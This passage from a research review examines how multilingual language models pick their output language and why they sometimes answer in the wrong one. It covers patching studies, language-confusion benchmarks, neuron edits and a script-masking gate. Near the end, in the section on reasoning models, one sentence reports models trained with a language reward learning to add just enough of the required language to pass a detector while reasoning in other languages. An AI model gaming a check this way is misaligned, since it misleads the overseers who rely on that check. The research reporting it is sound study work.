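Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, provide a second causal check on the late layers. They recorded how often each feed-forward neuron was active for text in 21 languages and kept those active mainly for one or two. In Llama 3.1 8B, these neurons were concentrated in layers 17–28, peaking at layers 27 and 28. The logit lens showed words in the output language mostly in layers 25–30.

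To change the language of the model's answers, the researchers asked it short questions such as "How are you today?", switched off the neurons for the question's language and added the average activity of the neurons for another language. The model answered in the new language in 42% of cases when the researchers used the most selective 1% of neurons, and in 55% when they used the top 5%. Adding activity without switching anything off worked in 31–43% of cases. In one example, the model answered a German question in Japanese.

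The neurons therefore affect the language of the answer, but the intervention doesn't show at which layer the model chooses that language, because it changes neurons in many layers at once. Their position suggests that they help turn a request into words. In the same model, Qian and Scherrer could transfer English at layer 13, before most of these neurons, and the output language became readable near the end of the neurons' range.

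Gurgurov and colleagues also measured how mixed the decoded languages were at each layer. In Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, the mixture increased from around layer 20, which they interpret as evidence of a late decision. In the Aya Expanse models, it started high and decreased. An increase could mean only that words in the output language had begun to appear beside English ones, so it fits a late change in what can be decoded better than a late arrival of the request for that language.

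### Depths compared across studies

Dividing a layer's number by the model's total number of layers gives its relative depth, which makes models of different sizes easier to compare. Some studies count layers from 0 and others from 1, which shifts the relative depth by about 0.03 in a 32-layer model. In the table, "patch" means a patch at the last position, and "lens" means the logit lens.

| Study | Model (layers) | Task | Measure | Layer | Depth |
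| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dumas and colleagues | Llama 2 7B (32) | Word translation | Patch: Chinese to Italian | 12 | 0.38 |
| *Separating Syntax from Language* | Aya Expanse 8B (32) | Phrase translation | Patch: French to Dutch | 15 | 0.47 |
| *Separating Syntax from Language* | Llama 3 8B (32) | Phrase translation | Patch: French to Dutch | 17 | 0.53 |
| *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* | mT5-xl (24 in the decoder) | Fact recall | Patch: other languages to English | 15–19 | 0.63–0.79 |
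| Qian and Scherrer | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Sentence translation | Patch: other languages to English | 13 | 0.41 |
| Qian and Scherrer | Gemma 3 4B (34) | Sentence translation | Patch: other languages to English | 16 | 0.47 |
| Qian and Scherrer | Qwen3.5 9B (32) | Sentence translation | Patch: other languages to English | 18 | 0.56 |
| Qian and Scherrer | Gemma 3 4B (34) | Sentence translation | Patch: Khmer to Chinese, Hindi or Russian | 22–24 | 0.65–0.71 |
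| Qian and Scherrer | Gemma 3 4B (34) | Sentence translation | Patch: between related languages | 24 | 0.71 |
| Qian and Scherrer | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Sentence translation | Patch: between related languages | 24 | 0.75 |
| Qian and Scherrer | Qwen3.5 9B (32) | Sentence translation | Patch: between related languages | 28 | 0.88 |
| Tamo and colleagues | BLOOM-7.1B (30) | Exam questions | Lens: output language recovers | 20 | 0.67 |
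| Qian and Scherrer | Gemma 3 4B (34) | Sentence translation | Lens: Cyrillic begins to rise | 24 | 0.71 |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Short questions | Lens: output language appears | 25–30 | 0.78–0.94 |
| Tamo and colleagues | Qwen3-32B (64) | Exam questions | Lens: output language overtakes English | 55 | 0.86 |
| Wendler and colleagues | Llama 2 70B (80) | Word translation | Lens: Chinese overtakes English | 70 | 0.88 |

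The two results furthest apart in the table, 0.38 and 0.88 for word translation in Llama 2, are compatible because Dumas and colleagues measured when a request could change another run, while Wendler and colleagues measured when the output became readable. They come from models of different sizes, but a similar gap appears within Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.41 for a transferable request for English to at least 0.78 for readable words in the output language.

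Differences in measurement may also explain some of the disagreement about patches into languages other than English. The depths of 0.38–0.53 for Italian and Dutch come from next-token probabilities, whereas the later depths for Gemma come from finished sentences after a patch to the first token alone. A patch at layer 18 might make Gemma begin in Russian but not continue in it. Scoring the first token in both designs would show how much of the disagreement remains.

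Even when the task, the patch and the score are the same, the same language switch happens at different depths in different models. The switch to English happens at depths from 0.41 in Llama 3.1 to 0.56 in Qwen3.5, and the much rarer switch between related languages happens at depths from 0.71 in Gemma to 0.88 in Qwen3.5.

The lens results also differ between models. Tamo and colleagues applied the same method and exam to BLOOM and Qwen3-32B, but the output language recovered at 0.67 in BLOOM and overtook English at 0.86 in Qwen. Part of this gap comes from the criterion, since BLOOM had no English lead to overcome. Training data is a likely reason for the rest, but the two models also differ in size and design.

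### What stays open after the last position has changed

After a patch at the last position, that position can still attend to the language label and worked examples in the prompt. The fact-recall researchers measured how long it keeps using other parts of a prompt. They blocked its attention to chosen words across a sliding window of six layers in XGLM and seven in EuroLLM, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer fell.

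Blocking every word except the subject of the question (such as "France") hurt performance at all depths in both models. In XGLM the effect was greatest in the early layers but continued to the end, while in EuroLLM it peaked once early and again late. The late peak could be where the output language arrives, since patching results suggest that the relation arrives first. But the blocked words convey both the relation and the language, so the experiment cannot separate them.

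The same method could directly test at which layer the output language is fixed. In a translation prompt, one could block attention from the last position to the label and the examples from layer $j$ onwards. If the answer stayed in Russian when $j$ was 18 but not when it was 16, the information that sets the language would have reached the last position by layer 18. Replacing "Russian" with "Khmer" at the label and example positions, instead of blocking attention to them, would show whether a competing request could still change the answer. Information about one word may spread to neighbouring positions, so the intervention would have to cover all of them.

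Even that would settle the language of only one token, since the model can switch languages at each new token. If it had an independent 1% chance of leaving Russian at each token, only about 37% of 100-token answers would stay in Russian throughout ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). In fact the chances are not independent, because the Russian already written is evidence that the next word should be Russian.

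At the start of a translation, the last position has to get the output language from the label or the examples. Later, it can also use the words already generated. The requested language may therefore become available at a different layer for the twentieth token than for the first. Repeating the layer sweep at several points in a long answer would show whether the layers found for the first token still matter later in the answer.

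## Language confusion: when the meaning is right and the language is wrong

Because a model settles the language anew at each token, it can go wrong anywhere in an answer. Language confusion means answering wholly or partly in a language the user did not ask for. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, classify these errors by how much of the answer they affect. One of their prompts asks, in German, how to calculate the Gini index, a measure of inequality. A model could fail at three levels:

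- **Whole response:** it gives the entire explanation in English.
- **Line:** it explains the index in German but adds a final paragraph in English.
- **Word:** it writes a German sentence with a stray English word, such as "Der Index misst die inequality der Einkommen".

Not all mixing is an error. Bilingual people switch languages on purpose, and Japanese writers use the Latin letters "AI" in ordinary sentences.

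### Scoring the language of an answer

Marchisio and colleagues built the Language Confusion Benchmark, which covers 15 languages. In 2,600 of its prompts, the user writes in the language the model should answer in. Another 4,500 are in English and ask for an answer in another language, for example with "Respond in French". A program called fastText identifies the language of each line of the answer.

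Let $R$ be the set of all responses, $E_L$ those with at least one line in the wrong language, and $E_W$ those with a stray word. The line-level and word-level pass rates are

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|},$$

and a combined score is their harmonic mean. Suppose that 40 of 100 responses contain a line in the wrong language, and 6 of the other 60 contain a stray word. The line-level rate is 60%, the word-level rate is 90% and the combined score is 72%, although only 54 responses are free of errors.

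For languages such as Arabic and Japanese, the word-level check looks for English words, but for German it looks only for characters from another script, so it would miss "inequality". The benchmark also cuts answers off at 100 tokens, which makes it less likely to catch a switch late in an answer. None of its scores measures whether the answer is correct.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

These were some of the line-level pass rates in 2024:

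| Model | Prompt in the answer's language | English prompt asking for another language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| Command R | 98.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |

Researchers still use the benchmark. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) applies it to models that learn a task from examples in another language. In this setting, the paper treats confusion as a more fundamental measure than task performance, because nobody can judge the quality of a French answer if the model wrote it in English. *TLPO* (2026), which trains models to avoid confusion, evaluates them under two rules, one that ignores English words and one that counts them as errors.

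Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, avoided the benchmark because mixing languages is natural in answers to some of its prompts and its language detector makes mistakes. They had models translate sentences into languages such as Hebrew and Thai, and kept only sentences whose human translation contained no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in the output was an error. GPT-5-Chat made this error in 0.67% of translations, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0.50%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.35% and Qwen3-235B in 5.07%. Stray Chinese or Japanese characters were rarer, appearing in none of Claude's translations and at most 2.27%, for Qwen. By late 2025, mixing scripts was uncommon in the leading commercial models, at least in translation. The test cannot detect a switch between two languages that share a script.

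### Three possible causes

An answer in the wrong language can arise in at least three ways, which call for different repairs.

| Cause | What happens at the last position | What should repair it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing signal | Nothing there specifies the right language | A clearer instruction or an example |
| Overridden signal | The request is there, but something favours another language more strongly | Weakening the competitor |
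| Sampling accident | The right language has the most likely token, but the model draws another one | Always choosing the most likely token |

Command R's language confusion before instruction tuning (the training that teaches a model to follow requests) seems to come from a missing signal. When Marchisio and colleagues gave it English prompts that asked for another language, it complied 1.1% of the time. A question-and-answer format raised this to 20.9%, and one worked example raised it to 90.7%. The example was in a different language from the one requested, so it could not have shown the model which language to use. It probably showed the model that it should act on the instruction.

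Sometimes the prompt doesn't specify a language for the answer. *OLA* (2026) studies this case, where users mix languages in a request and the model has to infer the answer's language from context.

The older Llama models are better candidates for overriding. On prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese, the base version of Llama 2 70B stayed in the right language 98.5% of the time, but the instruction-tuned version did so only 6.0% of the time. So the original training had taught the model to recognise these languages and continue in them. Marchisio and colleagues attribute the drop to instruction tuning that was mostly in English. When they tuned Command R's base model on English data alone, its pass rate fell from 86.2% to 77.8%. When 10% of the tuning data was in other languages, the pass rate rose to 98.3%. These scores alone don't show whether English tuning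 overrides the request or stops it from forming.

### Confusion points and the role of chance

The confusion point is the token at which an answer switches to the wrong language. Marchisio and colleagues proposed that these switches tend to happen when many plausible next tokens have similar probabilities.

Most models do not always write the most likely token. In nucleus sampling, the model ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and draws from that set. A setting called temperature, $T$, flattens or sharpens the probabilities first:

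$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_s e^{z_s/T}},$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$. Marchisio and colleagues illustrate this with the text "the quick brown" and five candidates, one of them the Chinese word for "fox". With $p = 0.75$, the probabilities are:

| Candidate | Logit | Probability at $T=0.5$ | Chance of being drawn | Probability at $T=1$ | Chance of being drawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
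| fox | 0.75 | 0.559 | 0.660 | 0.365 | 0.418 |
| dog | 0.20 | 0.186 | 0.220 | 0.210 | 0.241 |
| cube | −0.10 | 0.102 | 0.121 | 0.156 | 0.179 |
| 狐狸 | −0.20 | 0.084 | 0 | 0.141 | 0.162 |
| after | −0.30 | 0.069 | 0 | 0.128 | 0 |

The model's logits are the same at both temperatures. At the lower temperature, the probabilities of the top three candidates add up to 0.847, which is enough to fill the nucleus, so the model can't sample the Chinese word. At the higher temperature, they add up to only 0.731, so the nucleus also includes the Chinese word, and the model switches to Chinese about one time in six.

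The evidence that real switches work this way came from 15 Chinese prompts given to Command R. Five of the answers contained English, with nine confusion points among about 1,500 tokens. At those points, the nucleus held 3.56 tokens on average, compared with 1.61 elsewhere, and the entropy was 1.23, compared with 0.36.

The sample is small, and the comparison is also biased. A model can draw its second or third choice only where the nucleus has more than one token, but the average for the other positions includes many where the nucleus has only one. Any token drawn by accident, such as an odd Chinese synonym, would therefore also tend to appear where the nucleus is large. A fairer comparison would be with positions where the model drew a Chinese token that was not its first choice.

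In Command R, raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the average word-level pass rate (the share of answers with no stray words from another language) from 97.2% to 86.5%, so random sampling causes many of the stray words. But almost 3% of answers contained one even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token.

Chance explains much less of the confusion that affects whole lines. For English prompts asking for another language, no temperature or nucleus size that Marchisio and colleagues tried raised Command R's line-level pass rate above 68.2%. They also tried beam search, which extends several partial answers at once to find a more probable complete answer. Going from one partial answer to ten raised the word-level pass rate from 94.9% to 96.7%, but lowered the line-level pass rate from 74.1% to 68.4%. The answers to which Command R assigned the highest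 probability were therefore more often in the wrong language. If lines in the wrong language were accidents, a better search for probable answers should have removed them.

### The final layers of Llama 3

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) studied the internals of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, using benchmark prompts in the language the model should answer in. To test how much depends on the confusion point, they first replaced the token at each one with the token that a multilingual version of the same model would have written. This raised the line-level pass rate from 36.5% to 68.9%. Changing a single token is therefore often enough to keep an answer in the right language, although almost a third of the answers still failed.

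They then compared correct and confused answers in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. For each layer, they used the tuned lens to find the ten most likely tokens and counted how many were in English and how many were in the requested language. English dominated the early and middle layers in both groups, which fits the early pull to English that Qian and Scherrer describe. In the last few layers, the requested language overtook English in correct answers but not just before a confusion point.

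Nie and colleagues conclude that a failed transition in the final layers causes the confusion. But they chose the confused cases because the next token was in the wrong language, so the last layer had to look different from cases where the language was right. The tuned lens is also trained to predict the final output, which could make the layers before the last one look different too. The failure might have begun much earlier, for example if the request for Arabic never reached the last position.

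To find the components responsible, they scored every feed-forward neuron by its effect on the unwanted token $w$:

$$\text{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid h + a + v) - \log p(w \mid h + a).$$

Here $h$ is the state entering the layer, $a$ is the attention output and $v$ is the neuron's contribution. The highest scores were concentrated in the final layers. The method favours those layers because it measures how directly a neuron promotes a word and does not count an earlier neuron's influence on later ones.

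For the edit, Nie and colleagues set the activity of 100 out of about 459,000 neurons to zero. They chose the neurons whose importance dropped most from the original model to the multilingual one. The table gives the percentage of lines in the right language.

| Language | Original | After the edit | Multilingual version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 24.0 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| Russian | 28.2 | 89.4 | 100.0 |
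| Turkish | 37.6 | 57.3 | 96.9 |
| Japanese | 17.4 | 50.0 | 95.8 |
| Korean | 23.5 | 40.3 | 100.0 |
| Average of 14 languages | 35.7 | 77.8 | 97.9 |

Switching off the neurons that most often ranked as important did not change the average, so how the neurons are chosen matters. Nie and colleagues describe the edit as on a par with multilingual tuning for most languages. That is generous, since the average is still 20 points lower and Korean hardly benefits.

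The edit did little harm on the general tests. Accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9% on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and from 98.4% to 98.2% on sentiment classification. Perplexity improved from 25.8 to 21.8. But XNLI is a weak check for this model, whose accuracy was not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

The successful edits are evidence that the zeroed neurons had been overriding a signal for the correct language. Setting neurons to zero adds no information about which language the user wrote in, so if the model then writes Chinese, that information must already have been available from the prompt or other parts of the network. Where the edit failed, as it mostly did for Korean, either the signal was too weak or other components also pushed the output towards English. Tamo and colleagues likewise corrected the language by selectively training the last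 layers, which used information that the earlier layers already supplied.

Activity associated with the wrong language can also build up before the model switches to it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, tracked a Chinese-language feature in answers that unexpectedly switched to Chinese. In five models, the feature's average activity before thresholding rose over the tokens leading up to the switch. Subtracting its direction from the final layer at the token just before the switch made the switch less likely, while subtracting an unrelated language's feature had almost no effect. The gradual rise is hard to explain purely by chance at a single token, though it could partly reflect a topic that often comes up in Chinese text.

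The same study trained models to keep the values of such features low when writing in other languages. In one comparison, this cut the share of answers with stray Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22% in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but only from 0.96% to 0.66% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Scores rose on some general tests and fell on others.

### Masking the wrong scripts

Zhang and colleagues examined confusion points in Qwen3-8B, which are positions where a candidate token is in a different language from the text before it. The wrong-language token was the most likely one at 56.7% of these points. Always choosing the most likely token therefore lowered the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%. However, a token in the right language was among the top three 99.3% of the time.

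They trace part of the problem to the unembedding matrix. The logit of token $i$ is

$$z_i = \lVert h\rVert\,\lVert e_i\rVert\cos(h, e_i),$$

where $h$ is the final hidden state and $e_i$ is the token's output vector. A token can score highly because $h$ points towards its vector or because the vector is long. Suppose that $h$ has length 10. A Hebrew token with a vector of length 1 and a cosine of 0.50 gets a logit of 5.0, while a Chinese token with a length of 1.2 and a cosine of 0.45 gets 5.4. The Chinese token wins although the state points more towards the Hebrew one. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens were among the longest 5% of vectors, compared with 0.14% of tokens from less common scripts. Length cannot explain confusion between English and Chinese, since both have many long vectors.

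The Language Confusion Gate is a small network that reads the final hidden state and predicts which kinds of token the model may write next. Zhang and colleagues build and use it as follows:

1. They sort the vocabulary into Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, and everything else.
2. They divide each logit by the length of the token's vector and note which groups the leading candidates belong to.
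3. They train the gate to predict those groups and leave the language model unchanged.
4. During generation, the gate masks Chinese, Japanese or Latin tokens that it does not permit and that the model could otherwise draw.

The gate never masks the script of the preceding word, and it does nothing if none of the model's top candidates is a permitted token. The table gives the percentage of translations with each error, without and with the gate.

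| Model | Stray Chinese or Japanese | Stray Latin letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 → 0.1 | 12.1 → 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0 → 0.0 | 4.4 → 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 → 0.4 | 8.4 → 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1.0 → 0.5 |

Translation quality stayed about the same or rose slightly. Qwen3-8B solved 84.4% of programming problems in Arabic and Hebrew within ten attempts with the gate, down from 86.7% without it. The gate also suppresses some legitimate mixing. In translations where the human version contained Latin letters, Qwen3-8B used them 46.3% of the time without the gate and 25.9% with it. The rate in Zhang and colleagues' human reference translations was 38.4%. The gate permitted 86.7% of the English words that human judges considered natural. It can't correct an English word in a Spanish sentence, because both languages use Latin script.

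The gate's only input is the model's own final state, so that state must indicate the right script in most of the cases the gate repairs. This is strong evidence that the signal is not missing there. However, the state may encode little more than "the text so far is in Hebrew", which would often be enough for the gate even if the state did not represent the user's request.

### Reasoning models that change language

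Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives them many more chances to switch languages. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites a test in 18 languages in which general-purpose models matched the user's language more than 95% of the time. Reasoning models matched it much less often, especially in the chain of thought.

The switch can depend on how hard the problem is. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, gave models mathematics problems in eight languages and told them to think and answer in the language of the question. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at school level and the next of the four difficulty levels.

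| Language | Correct answers | Thinking in the right language | Answer in the right language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bengali | 47.5% → 50.9% | 97.9% → 1.6% | 98.1% → 0.5% |
| Swahili | 4.5% → 35.7% | 89.9% → 1.9% | 85.3% → 1.6% |

The model solved more of the harder problems than the easier ones, apparently because it had stopped reasoning in Bengali or Swahili. The two difficulty levels contain different problems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language. Larger models can reason in the wrong language and still answer in the right one. Qwen3-30B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic when asked to, but its final answers were in the right language at least 90% of the time in all eight languages, even on the hardest problems.

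In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of language more directly by giving three DeepSeek models logic puzzles and blocking every token outside a chosen script during the chain of thought. Forcing Latin script raised accuracy on Hindi puzzles by 44–115% in relative terms but lowered it on Chinese puzzles. The models mixed languages more as difficulty increased, and the scripts that the logit lens found in the hidden layers changed in step with those in the written reasoning. That correlation is based on seven levels of difficulty and doesn't show which causes the other.

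Some models switch languages even when they know the user's language well. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found mixing in 77.4% of QwQ-32B-Preview's answers to Chinese mathematics prompts, but only 0.6% of its answers to English ones.

Training that rewards only a correct final answer gives the model no reason to keep to one language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that such a reward sets no upper limit on how far a chain of thought can drift from human language, although they doubt that mixing languages counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too. DeepSeek's developers found that rewarding the model for using the right language reduced mixing but hurt performance. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), models trained with such a reward learned to include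 enough of the required language to pass the language detector while still reasoning partly in English and Chinese. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, instead treat some switches as useful, and find that small, carefully chosen datasets can change how models switch.

For these models, "confusion" may be the wrong word for switching languages in the chain of thought, because a model that reasons in English and answers in Arabic has still answered the user in the right language.

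### Do the failures show that meaning and language are separate?

In Shafique and Marchisio's medium-level Bengali problems, 50.9% of answers were correct but only 0.5% were in Bengali, so at least 50% were correct and in the wrong language. Such answers seem to suggest that a model handles meaning and choice of language independently, but the evidence is limited because many of them are numbers, which are the same in every language.

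Even when a model answers in words, a right answer in the wrong language is weak evidence that its concepts are independent of language. Suppose that a model binds every concept to a language, and that English is its default. It could understand an Arabic question, retrieve the answer as an English word and write that word, giving the right meaning in the wrong language without any language-free concept. The error shows only that the content does not depend on writing in the requested language.

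Repairs come closer to a test because they change the language of the answer while the question stays the same. If Nie and colleagues' edit turned a correct English answer into an equally correct Chinese one, the edited neurons would affect the answer's language but not its content. Nie and colleagues didn't check whether each answer kept its meaning, though. They measured the edited answers' language and fluency, and the model's scores on separate tasks. Zhang and colleagues' stable translation scores are better evidence, but language confusion was so rare that damage to the repaired sentences alone would hardly have changed the average.

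If changing the language reliably changed the content, that would count against their independence. For example, models are less accurate when they reason in Hindi script, but this result comes from long computations in which every written word becomes input for the next step. A model could represent concepts and languages separately and still reason badly in Hindi because it has had little practice writing Hindi proofs.

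An edit meant to change what a model says can also change the language it answers in. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) trained models to forget certain information, using only English data. Afterwards, Qwen2 answered mostly in Chinese whatever the language of the question, while Llama 2 showed no such effect. This does not show that content and language share a representation, because training to suppress English answers may also have taught Qwen2 to avoid English.

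A stronger test would start with a question that the model answers correctly but in the wrong language. At the confusion point, the experimenter would replace only the outputs of the language heads, using outputs from a different question that the model answered in the right language. If the answer switched to the right language and kept its meaning, the error would come from a language signal that doesn't depend on the question. If the switch worked only with outputs from the same question, the language signal would depend on the content.
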